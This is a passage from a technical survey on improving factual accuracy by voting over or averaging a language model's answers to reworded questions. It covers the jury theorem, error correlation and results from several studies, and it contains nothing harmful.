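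Partial answers can make the count depend on the order of the replies. Chejarla's rule for dates treats a missing month or day as compatible with anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which don't match each other. If software compares each new reply with the first member of each existing group, all three replies form one group when "2000" comes first, but when it comes last, the other two are already in separate groups and it joins whichever group was formed first.

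Other methods group replies by meaning. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) samples replies to several phrasings of a question and turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Replies with similar enough embeddings form a group, and the most frequent reply in each group represents it. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) uses a weighted vote, adding up the model's confidence within each group instead of counting replies. A similarity threshold is hard to choose for facts, because "born in 1882" and "born in 1883" are very similar sentences but different answers.

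The entailment test from the previous section can also compare answers. *VISTA* (2026) links two replies only if a model judges that each implies the other, then groups all replies connected by links. The order in which replies are compared no longer matters, but a chain of links can put two replies in the same group even if they don't imply each other.

A language model can also group all the replies in one call. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has the model write a group number beside each reply and ignore hedges such as "I guess". This handles abbreviations and synonyms well, but the model still has to decide how specific an answer must be. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a model to grade answers and requires each reply to be at least as specific as the reference answer. A vote has no reference answer, so the designer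 must decide whether "Germany" counts as a vote for Erlangen, Nuremberg or neither.

There may be no single correct way to group the answers, as *Calibrated?* (2026) notes about medical answers. Suppose two of five replies recommend paracetamol and the other three recommend ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac. If the software counts individual drugs, paracetamol wins with two votes. But the other three drugs are all anti-inflammatories of the same class, which wins with three votes if the software counts classes.

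Answers with the same meaning also need to be matched when combining probabilities, because a model may divide its probability among several ways of writing an answer. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, give an example where "devoted" has a probability of 0.04 and its synonym "dedicated" has 0.94. They add up the probabilities of such paraphrases before comparing answers. *CUSP* (2026), which averages over several models instead of several wordings, also builds a shared list of meanings before averaging.

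Combining different forms of the same answer is especially important when the probabilities from each wording are multiplied. Suppose wording 1 gives "Erlangen" 0.70 and "Erlangen, Germany" 0.01, wording 2 gives them 0.01 and 0.70, and both give "Nuremberg" 0.20. If the software treats the two forms of Erlangen as separate answers, each gets 0.007 and Nuremberg wins with 0.04. If it adds the two forms together first, Erlangen gets 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.50, and wins.

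### Ties, refusals and long answers

A vote can end in a tie, especially with few wordings. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues note that voting offers no clear way to break a tie except at random, but they used the last answer so that others could reproduce their results. A random choice can give users different answers from the same replies, and the last answer depends on an arbitrary order. It may be better to use the answer to the user's original question, since no rewriter has changed that question's meaning.

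Refusals also need a rule. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) uses a grader to check whether a reply commits to one answer, several or none, and software that combines answers can run the same check before counting votes. If "I don't know" counts as an answer, two refusals beat one vote each for Erlangen, Nuremberg and Munich. If it doesn't, a single "Nuremberg" beats four refusals, and the user sees no sign of the refusals. Counting refusals is more cautious, but Faghih and colleagues found that rewording alone can cause a refusal, so counting them can suppress a fact that the model would recall in most wordings.

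Long answers almost never match word for word, so software can't count them directly. Instead, it can ask the model to choose among its own answers, or return the reply most similar to the others. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a few special tokens that summarise each reply as an embedding. Their score for reply i is the average of exp(Sᵢⱼ/0.5) over the other replies j, where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two embeddings. The exponential gives close neighbours more influence than outliers.

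They tested this on ten sampled replies to one wording. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, it did about as well as counting strings, with 74.1% against 72.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55.5% against 56.1% for Qwen3-8B. On long answers to TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers by 0.8 to 3.6 points over a single reply. However, two long biographies that differ only in the birthplace are very similar texts, so the conflict may barely lower their similarity score. If the user wants one fact, it is probably safer to extract that fact from each reply and count how often each version appears.

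### The first experiments

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues were among the first to combine prompts for factual recall. They tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on 41 relations such as place of death or manufacturer. Each relation had one hand-written prompt and up to 1,000 facts.

They mined more prompts from Wikipedia sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". They made others by translating prompts into German and back. They ranked the prompts by accuracy on separate training facts and averaged the log probabilities from the best few. They also learned a weight for each prompt, separately for each relation. The table shows the best result of each kind across the sets of prompts they tried.

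| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Best single prompt | 34.1% | 39.4% |
| Equal average of the top three or five | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| Learned weights | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| At least one prompt right | 52.6% | 56.1% |

For BERT-large, most of the improvement came from finding a better single prompt. Averaging the prompts equally added only 1.2 points to that, while learned weights added 4.5. The learned weights were often concentrated on one prompt, such as "x who converted to y", which received 0.615 for religion. The last row is an upper bound and can't be used as a method, because it requires knowing which prompt is right.

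Learning the weights required an average of about 950 known facts per relation, which a chatbot doesn't have for an arbitrary question. The gain also depends partly on common answers. When Jiang and colleagues gave every distinct answer equal importance, the best weighted result for BERT-base was 26.6%, compared with 22.8% for the hand-written prompts.

They found that averaging log probabilities beat averaging probabilities for the mined prompts, and suggested this was because it penalises answers that any one prompt makes very unlikely. One of their examples fits this explanation. When asked who developed DirectX, BERT's top answer was Intel with the hand-written prompt, but Microsoft, the right answer, with a mined prompt and a paraphrased one. If we apply the three rules to their published figures, voting and averaging log probabilities both return Microsoft, but averaging probabilities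 returns Intel because the hand-written prompt gave Intel such a high probability.

### Sampling from a combined distribution

Software can also draw an answer at random in proportion to the combined scores, instead of returning the highest-scoring one. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a program samples from the average of the answer probabilities under several prompts, its expected accuracy is the average of the prompts' accuracies, so it can't beat the best prompt.

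The limit doesn't apply to returning the most probable answer. Suppose three wordings each give the right answer a probability of 0.4 and give the other 0.6 to a wrong answer that differs for each wording. In the average, the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer has 0.2. Sampling from the average is then right 40% of the time, while choosing the most probable answer is right every time.

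For free text, software can multiply the probabilities that each prompt gives a whole answer, or multiply them token by token as it writes. Chan and colleagues combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" in GPT-2, an early model. Multiplying token by token favored generic endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a probable first word after both prompts. Multiplying whole answers favored names such as Carl Sagan. The whole-answer scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token scores.

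No program can score every possible answer, so the method builds ten partial answers at once, reweights them as they grow and replaces poor ones with copies of better ones. In tests with two prompts and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the product and the minimum usually beat the average. On a word-sorting task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.1% with its better prompt alone, 37.5% with the average, 41.2% with the product and 43.2% with the minimum. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and the task closest to factual recall, no rule beat the better prompt for any of the three models. The method was also slow. On one task it took 4.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.33 seconds for Llama alone.

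### Asking again when the answers conflict

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (*RE-PRESENT*, 2026) make extra calls only for disputed questions. Five different models first answer a multiple-choice question, and the software multiplies the probabilities they assign to each option. Across seven benchmarks, multiplying gave the right answer 80.3% of the time for a group of smaller models, compared with 78.8% for a plurality vote. For a group of larger models, the figures were 86.7% and 86.4%. These were different models answering the same wording, so the advantage may not carry over to one model answering several wordings.

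If no more than three of the five models agree, each model answers two format variants of the question. One contains only the two leading options, and the other lists all the options in reverse order. The final score of each leading option o is

S(o) = s₁(o) + w × s₂(o)

where s₁ is the sum of the log probabilities from the first round and s₂ is the same sum over the two variants, counting only the two leading options. Xiong and colleagues chose w on separate training questions, and the best value was 1 for both groups. When they can't read an answer from a model's first reply, they give all the options equal probability, so that the reply has no effect on the ranking.

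Accuracy rose to 81.5% for the smaller models and 87.5% for the larger ones, which generated 32% and 25% more tokens, respectively. Repeating the disputed questions unchanged added less than 0.4 points for either group, so the gain seems to come mainly from changing the format. When the smaller models had split three to two, the second round corrected 13.1% of the answers but changed 6.7% from right to wrong.

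The variants also helped identify which predictions to trust. On disputed questions, a smaller model's first answer was right 53.6% of the time if the model kept it when the options were reversed, but only 27.6% if it switched. Xiong and colleagues trained a classifier to use such signals to pick the most trustworthy model for each question. Its picks were right on 56.5% of the disputed questions for the smaller models and 53.2% for the larger ones. Adding the new log probabilities did better, at 58.9% and 57.5%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a single trust score per model loses information about which options gained support. But the final choice is always between the two leading options, so the second round can't recover a right answer that came third in the first.

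## When can combining answers correct an error, and when can it not?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that underlies most arguments for voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each juror independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If the chance is below one half, the opposite holds, and the majority of a very large jury is almost certain to be wrong.

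For rewordings, the jurors are the model's answers to different versions of one question. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least three out of five are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 20% | 5.8% |

If p is 60% for half of a test's questions and 40% for the rest, a single answer scores 50% on average. The vote also scores 50%, because it gains 8.3 points on the 60% questions and loses 8.3 on the 40% questions. Adding more votes increases the gains and losses equally.

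### What a vote converges on

Under deterministic decoding, a model always gives the same reply to the same wording, so the randomness comes from the choice of wordings. If software draws rewordings at random from all the acceptable ones, p is the share of acceptable wordings that the model answers correctly, and a vote over five rewordings uses a small sample to estimate which answer the model gives most often across all of them.

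*Paris* and *Lyon* are rarely the only candidates, so the theorem needs a version for more than two answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves one for randomly drawn members of an ensemble. A plurality vote over K independent members returns the most frequent answer with a probability of at least

1 − (A − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the lead of the most frequent answer over the runner-up. Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is true. If most wordings of the Redpath question draw "London" from the model, more rewordings only make London more certain to win.

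The formula also shows that five votes are too few to reliably identify the most frequent answer when its lead is small. With three possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, it takes about 740 votes to guarantee a 95% chance of identifying that answer. This estimate is conservative, but even a rough normal approximation gives a number near 200.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that, as more answers are added, the accuracy of a plurality vote on a test approaches the share of questions for which the right answer is the most common one. A large vote therefore raises the score only if that share is higher than the accuracy of a single answer.

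### How scattered errors help

The right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split. Suppose again that each of five votes has a 40% chance of being right, but that no two wrong votes ever agree. Two right votes are then enough to win, and there are at least two 66.3% of the time. If only one vote is right, all five answers tie, and a random choice among them is right a fifth of the time. Overall, the vote gives the right answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 31.7% when every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

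*Think More or Read More?* (2026) separates how often voters are wrong on the same questions from how often two wrong voters choose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, the probability that two wrong votes agree can't fall below 1/3 on average, because there are only three wrong options. On an open question, it can be close to zero.

Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer across wordings probably depends on why it gets the fact wrong. If it hasn't learned when a minor painter was born, it may give a different year for each wording. But it is likely to repeat a common misconception it has learned, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, under most wordings.

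A test of legal knowledge suggests that models share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote included weaker models, so combining one model's answers to several rewordings may not lower accuracy in the same way. Models are also more likely to agree when they choose from a few options than when they answer open questions. But if separately trained models choose the same wrong option, one model will probably choose it repeatedly when only the wording changes.

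### Why varied wordings can beat repeated sampling

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time for half of the wordings of a question and 40% of the time for the other half, or 60% on average. A majority vote over five samples of the user's wording is right 94.2% of the time if the wording is good and 31.7% if it is bad, or 63.0% on average. A majority vote over one sample from each of five randomly drawn wordings is right 68.3% of the time. With a very large number of votes, repeatedly sampling the user's wording would still fail for every user who chose a bad one, while voting across wordings would almost never fail.

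The variance of the average shows where the advantage comes from. Count a right reply as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Let W be the variance between wordings, meaning how much the probability of a right reply differs from one wording to the next, and let S be the average variance of single replies within one wording. For n_p wordings sampled n_s times each, the variance of the average is

W/n_p + S/(n_p n_s)

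In the example, W is 0.04 and S is 0.20. With six calls to the model, the possibilities include:

| Calls | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Six wordings, once each | 0.04/6 + 0.20/6 | 0.040 |
| Three wordings, twice each | 0.04/3 + 0.20/6 | 0.047 |
| One wording, six times | 0.04/1 + 0.20/6 | 0.073 |

All three use six replies, so they reduce S equally. Only new wordings reduce W. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that, in general, a fixed number of model runs gives the lowest variance with one run per unit, which here means one reply per wording. If making and checking each rewording has its own cost, c_p, and each reply costs c_r, the best number of replies per wording is instead √(c_p S / (c_r W)). When the two costs are equal, this gives 2.2 in the example, so about two replies per wording would be best.

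Lowering the variance brings the result closer to the model's average over wordings, which may favor the wrong answer. If the probabilities in the example were 0.6 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the majority of five answers would be right 31.7% of the time with varied wordings and 37.0% of the time with one random wording sampled five times. Repeated sampling does better here because some users would choose the good wording, which the other wordings would outvote if they were mixed in.

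The advantage of varied wordings also depends on the size of W, which is hard to measure well. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of the wording component as an upper bound because it can include random variation between runs. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that all the terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance of average scores on MMLU. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. However, those prompts left the benchmark questions unchanged, so the 2.7% figure gives little indication of how far rewording a question can shift its answer.

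### Error correlation and effective votes

Votes lose much of their value if they tend to be wrong together. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two votes, N votes reduce the variance of the average by as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent votes would. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight votes with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such votes would be worth no more than 1/r, or 3.3. In reasoning tests, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, at which no number of votes is worth more than about two.

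In the previous example, the correlation r between six samples of one wording is W/(W + S), or 1/6. They are equivalent to about 3.3 independent votes, which again gives a variance of 0.073. This correlation comes from the shared wording, so rewording removes it. But when researchers calculate r across a whole test, much of it comes from some questions being harder than others. Rewording a hard question doesn't remove that part, because the answer to every version is still the same obscure fact.

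The formula is also a poor guide to how much voting will improve accuracy. Suppose two tests have two possible answers per question, and the votes on any given question are independent. In test A, a single answer has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. In test B, the chance is 70% on four fifths of the questions and 20% on the rest.

| | Test A | Test B |
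|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 60% | 60% |
| Error correlation r | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of five votes | 63.0% | 68.1% |
| Accuracy of very many votes | 50% | 80% |

The formula gives the same result for both tests because their correlation and starting accuracy are identical. But a vote over many answers raises accuracy by 20 points on test B and lowers it by 10 on test A, where accuracy peaks at about five votes and then declines. The tests differ in how many questions the model answers correctly for most rewordings.

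Aksu (2026) argues in *Odds Law* that a cause of error affecting every vote, such as an ambiguous name, sets a lower limit on the error rate only if it can push the chance of a right vote below one half. If it reduces that chance from 90% to 60%, the errors become correlated, but enough votes can still overcome them. If it reduces the chance to 40%, more votes make the result worse.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that r can't determine how often all the voters are wrong together either. That rate caps the accuracy of any method that returns one of the voters' own answers. If all the rewordings produce wrong answers on the same 30% of questions, choosing among those answers can't score above 70%. Averaging or multiplying probabilities can occasionally exceed this cap by selecting an answer that wasn't the top choice for any wording.

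In practice, votes usually fall well short of the cap. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU. In every group, the best member got some questions wrong that another member got right. But the vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups. Among groups of similar ability, those whose members more often got the same questions wrong tended to gain less from voting. The best member is a demanding standard because a user may not know in advance which model it is. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of the groups.

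### Tests of repeated sampling

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) clearly demonstrates the unfavorable case of the jury theorem, in which voting makes a correct answer less likely. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times, always with the same prompt. A vote over the 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

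Both results can be true because the losses were usually smaller than the gains. If a model gives the right answer in 5% of its samples, voting lowers its chance of success almost to zero, a loss of only about 5 points. A question on which the right answer narrowly leads can gain 50 points or more. The percentage of questions harmed therefore makes voting sound worse than it was. It would still be useful to know which questions not to vote on. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%, although Bahuguna notes that this figure is too optimistic because the same samples were used to make the choice and measure the result. Two practical rules, one based on the agreement between samples and the other on the model's uncertainty about each token, did no better than voting on every question.

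Some errors appear in every sampled answer, so voting over those answers cannot correct them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's deterministic reply and all are wrong. Rewording the question might still correct such an error, because the 15 samples show only that it is stable under one wording.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, investigated why samples agree on wrong answers. They estimated how likely a model was to give each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those probabilities. For five open models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement in wrong majorities. A model's tendency to give one particular wrong answer to a question was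 therefore enough to explain the agreement, without any influence between samples or further shared cause.

For GPT-4.1 models, the simulation explained 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59 to 78% on AIME. One possible reason is that the GPT-4.1 results came from many people who each used their own prompts, so the most common wrong answer may have changed from one person's run to the next. If so, combining answers to different prompts would spread out some errors that repeating one prompt would concentrate on a single answer. The data can't confirm this, because the GPT-4.1 runs and the open-model runs also differed in model and sampling procedure.

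Reasoning before answering may make a model's wrong answers less varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each model answered every question in five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For Qwen3-8B, the probability rose from 38 to 51% on the MATH-500 mathematics set and from 65 to 77% on GPQA Diamond. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so it was not merely a result of reasoning leaving fewer and harder problems unsolved.

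Self-consistency didn't become less useful overall, since reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples produced about a quarter fewer errors than using a single sample, whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

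None of these four studies compared the combined answer from several rewordings of a question with the result of repeatedly sampling one wording. They support the jury theorem's implication that combining answers won't correct an error when the wrong answer is the most common one, which applies to rewordings as much as to repeated samples. They don't show how often a different wording would make the right answer the most common.

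### Tests of varied prompts

Nitarach used 50 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems to test whether varying the instructions would make a model's errors less correlated. gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, and a vote among its answers decided the final one. The standard prompt asked for step-by-step work, while three others told the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first.

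| Standard prompts | Other prompts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that more diversity meant worse performance, but the table doesn't support a steady decline. Scores with the standard prompt alone had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and the mixtures are all within that range. There is also no sign of a meaningful benefit. One likely reason is that the other instructions were worse, since eight attempts with any one of them solved between 36 and 39 problems. A new prompt can make errors less correlated and still harm the vote by making each attempt less accurate.

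Nitarach's other explanation is that random sampling had already removed the correlation, leaving nothing for new prompts to improve. The evidence for this is an artifact of the paper's formula, which estimates the correlation separately for each problem from the number of correct attempts and always simplifies to −1/(N − 1). With eight attempts, the estimate is −0.14 whatever the model did, so all 19 estimates came out negative.

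*Dipper* (2024), an earlier test with a small mathematics model, found a modest benefit from mixing prompts. A vote over seven different reasoning prompts scored 57.3%, compared with 55.8% for a vote over seven samples from the baseline prompt. When each of the seven prompts had its own vote over seven samples, the average score was 56.6%. So about half of the 1.5-point gain came from using better prompts than the baseline, and the rest came from mixing them.

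Neither experiment reworded the problems. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 paper by Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss that Zhang and colleagues cite, tested changes to the input that preserved its meaning. It reports that such changes don't raise the limit on majority voting's accuracy, because the errors stay just as correlated. A second model that read the full reasoning behind each answer did better than a vote. It could combine correct steps from different attempts, and it sometimes found the right solution even when every attempt had ended in the same wrong answer.

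This is the most direct evidence against expecting rewordings to make votes more independent, but it comes from logical reasoning, science, competition mathematics and programming. In those tasks, random sampling can already lead the model to reason differently each time, so a new wording may add little variety. Recalling a fact takes little or no reasoning, so wording may account for a larger share of the variation in answers, in which case rewordings could help more. However, if the model recalled a birthplace without reasoning, a second model has no reasoning to repair, and no wording can recover a fact that the model never learned.

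Existing figures for factual questions don't settle whether voting over rewordings can correct errors. On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues report that the vote was at most 0.1 points more accurate than the original wording for each of 13 models. But they took the vote over grades rather than answers. If two rewordings produce the right birthplace and three produce three different wrong ones, the majority grade is "incorrect", whereas a plurality vote over the answers would return the right place. Their method therefore misses the benefit of wrong answers differing from one another and may understate how much a vote over answers could help.

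## How much more accurate are the combined answers to factual questions?

Combining answers across rewordings has so far changed accuracy on factual questions only slightly, and has lowered it at least as often as raised it. Asking the question in other languages has produced much larger gains, but most of these come from finding a language in which the model answers more accurately, not from voting.

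### An idea from computer vision

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, ran what appears to be the first direct test with automatic rewordings and no training on known answers. They borrowed the method from computer vision, where pooling a classifier's results for altered copies of an image had made it more robust and less overconfident. Text is harder to vary safely than images, because replacing one word can change what a sentence asks, while a flipped photo of a cat still shows a cat. The kinds of variation also differ more, and *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) notes that rewording a question, misspelling it and altering an accompanying image may not be equally useful.

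Kamoda and colleagues took 12,500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, 500 for each of 25 relations such as place of death and official language. They wrote one question per relation and used software to produce 29 more versions: eight by synonym replacement, twenty by translation into five languages and back, and one by deleting common words. They tested seven models based on Google's T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters. For each of the 30 versions, they collected up to ten candidate answers with their probabilities. They then added up the probabilities of identical answers across all versions and returned the answer with the highest total, which gives the same result as averaging the probabilities.

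Accuracy rose for three models (T5-Small, T5-3B and T0_3B) and fell for the other four. Adding a single random rewording to the original question, which gives a bad rewording half the weight, caused a sudden drop in accuracy. The results settled only at around 20 to 30 prompts.

In one case, combining the answers corrected a mistake by T5-11B. When asked "What continent is Para District located on?", the model answered Africa, but Para is in Suriname, in South America. It answered North America when "located" was replaced with "based", but South America for three translated versions of the question, and the combined answer was right. One of the three translated versions had changed the district's name to "Pará County". Pará is a state in Brazil, so that version asked about a different place that happens to be on the same continent.

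In another case, combining the answers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The model correctly answered the original question, "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", with Heidelberg. The 30 prompts produced 18 different answers. "Erlangen, Germany" got seven votes and Heidelberg got four, so the software returned Erlangen. Some of the rewordings were nonsense. "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer swallow?" produced "the throat", and the four rewordings made by translating through Japanese were about "the goodly places" and produced answers such as the Mount of Olives.

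Better rewordings might not have kept the combined answer correct, though. The four prompts that produced Heidelberg were all the same sentence, because three translations had come back identical to the original. Changing "Where is" to "Where's", which is also correct English, made the model answer Erlangen. The model answered correctly for only one of about 25 distinct wordings.

Kamoda and colleagues nevertheless blamed most of the losses on poor rewordings. They repeated the test on the four T5 models with rewordings written by GPT-3, and left out the relation "follows" (as in "February follows January"), which their software had reworded especially badly. Combining then raised accuracy for every T5 model except the largest, including T5-Large, which had lost accuracy in the first test. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from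 GPT-3's rewordings.

They also tried counting answers instead of adding probabilities, and this lowered accuracy. This result is weak evidence against a plurality vote, because they counted all of the model's candidates for each prompt equally, even its tenth choice, while a plurality vote would count only its first.

Calibration improved more reliably than accuracy. Kamoda and colleagues measured confidence by dividing the combined answer's total probability by the total for all candidates. They sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and checked how many were right in each. With a single prompt, T5-3B and T5-11B often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Combining brought confidence closer to accuracy in all four models they compared, including T5-11B, whose accuracy had fallen. Some of this change may come from the way they measured confidence, since they used the model's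 own probability for single-prompt answers but a share of the total for combined ones. But the result suggests that combining can help software flag unreliable answers even when it doesn't produce more right ones.

### Accuracy in newer models

Faghih and colleagues ran the most careful test on modern chat models. They gave 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, a random sample of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA. SimpleQA is designed to be hard. According to *HalluLens* (2025), its questions have a single verifiable answer that doesn't change over time, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored below 40% on it.

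GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or a requested tone such as casual or polite. Filters removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Faghih and colleagues used four language models as judges to depend less on any single one. They accepted a grade only if at least three judges agreed, including the two stronger ones.

The table compares results on the benchmark's original wording with the average over the rewordings and with the majority grade, which is the grade the rewordings received most often.

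| Model | SimpleQA: original | Average | Majority | TruthfulQA: original | Average | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 56.6% | 55.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 15.2% | 15.1% | 70.6% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 52.3% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 62.4% |
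| Qwen3-8B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 30.9% | 28.8% | 26.8% |

On SimpleQA, the majority grade beat the original wording for only one of the 13 models, GPT-4.1, by 0.1 points. It did worse for ten. On TruthfulQA, it did better for four models and worse for seven, and the changes ranged from −4.2 to +3.4 points.

The original wording may be too high a baseline, however. Benchmark writers had time to polish their questions, and a model may have seen that exact wording in training. A user's own phrasing is probably closer to the average rewording. Against that baseline, the TruthfulQA results fit the jury theorem well. The majority grade beat the average for all eight models that averaged above 43%, and fell below it for all five that averaged under 39%. The differences were small, at most 2.3 points either way. On SimpleQA, where nearly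 every model is usually wrong, only GPT-4.1 gained, by one point.

### How rescues and losses cancel

Faghih and colleagues measure changes that average accuracy hides. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the original wording and the majority of rewordings receive different grades. They also report two flip rates: the share of originally right answers that stop being right when the majority is used, and the share of originally wrong or missing answers that become right.

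For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, the loss rate was 11.3% and the rescue rate 7.2%, but the loss rate applied to fewer answers. GPT-4.1 originally answered about 398 of the 1,040 questions correctly, which left about 642 to rescue. Taking the majority answer therefore lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46, for a net gain of 0.1 points. The mismatch rate was 13.9%, or about 145 questions. Besides the answers lost and gained, these include about 54 that changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

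GPT-4o lost about 66 right answers and gained 30, so its accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Qwen3-1.7B is the most extreme case of gains and losses cancelling out. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority grade, even though the grade changed for 23.1% of the questions.

GPT-4o's fall in accuracy also came with fewer errors:

| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
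|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 19.8% | 24.4% | 55.8% | 44.8% |
| Majority grade | 16.3% | 18.1% | 65.6% | 47.4% |

The majority answer was more often to decline, which removed both right and wrong answers. Someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer the second row. GPT-3.5 changed in the same direction, and its accuracy among attempted answers stayed almost constant, at 20.0% and 20.4%.

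### Voting over grades and voting over answers

A real system doesn't know which answers are correct, so it has to vote over the answers instead of the grades. Suppose a model answers five wordings of "When did Emmy Noether die?" as follows:

| Wording | Answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| When did Emmy Noether die? | 1935 | Correct |
| In what year did Emmy Noether's life end? | 1933 | Incorrect |
| What was the year of Emmy Noether's death? | 1935 | Correct |
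| Emmy Noether passed away in which year? | 1936 | Incorrect |
| Which year saw the death of Emmy Noether? | 1938 | Incorrect |

Two of the five answers give the correct year, 1935, and the other three each give a different wrong year. If each answer is graded first and the vote is over the grades, "incorrect" wins by three to two. If the vote is over the answers themselves, 1935 wins with two votes, because each wrong year has only one.

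If "correct" is the most common grade, a plurality vote will also pick the right answer, as long as the software recognises equivalent answers and treats refusals in the same way. This is because the right answer has more votes than all the wrong answers combined, and so more than any one of them. A plurality vote over the same replies would therefore score at least as high as the study's majority grades.

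Refusals widen the difference. If the three wrong replies had all been "I don't know", the majority grade would be "not attempted", but a vote that leaves out refusals would return 1935. This could matter a lot for GPT-4o, which declined more than half of the questions.

The study also measures the share of questions for which at least one rewording produced the right answer. This share is an upper limit on the accuracy of voting, because a vote can't return an answer that the model never gave. Faghih and colleagues compare it with the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every wording, and call the difference the reliability gap.

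| Model and test | Right in every wording | Original wording | Right in at least one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% |
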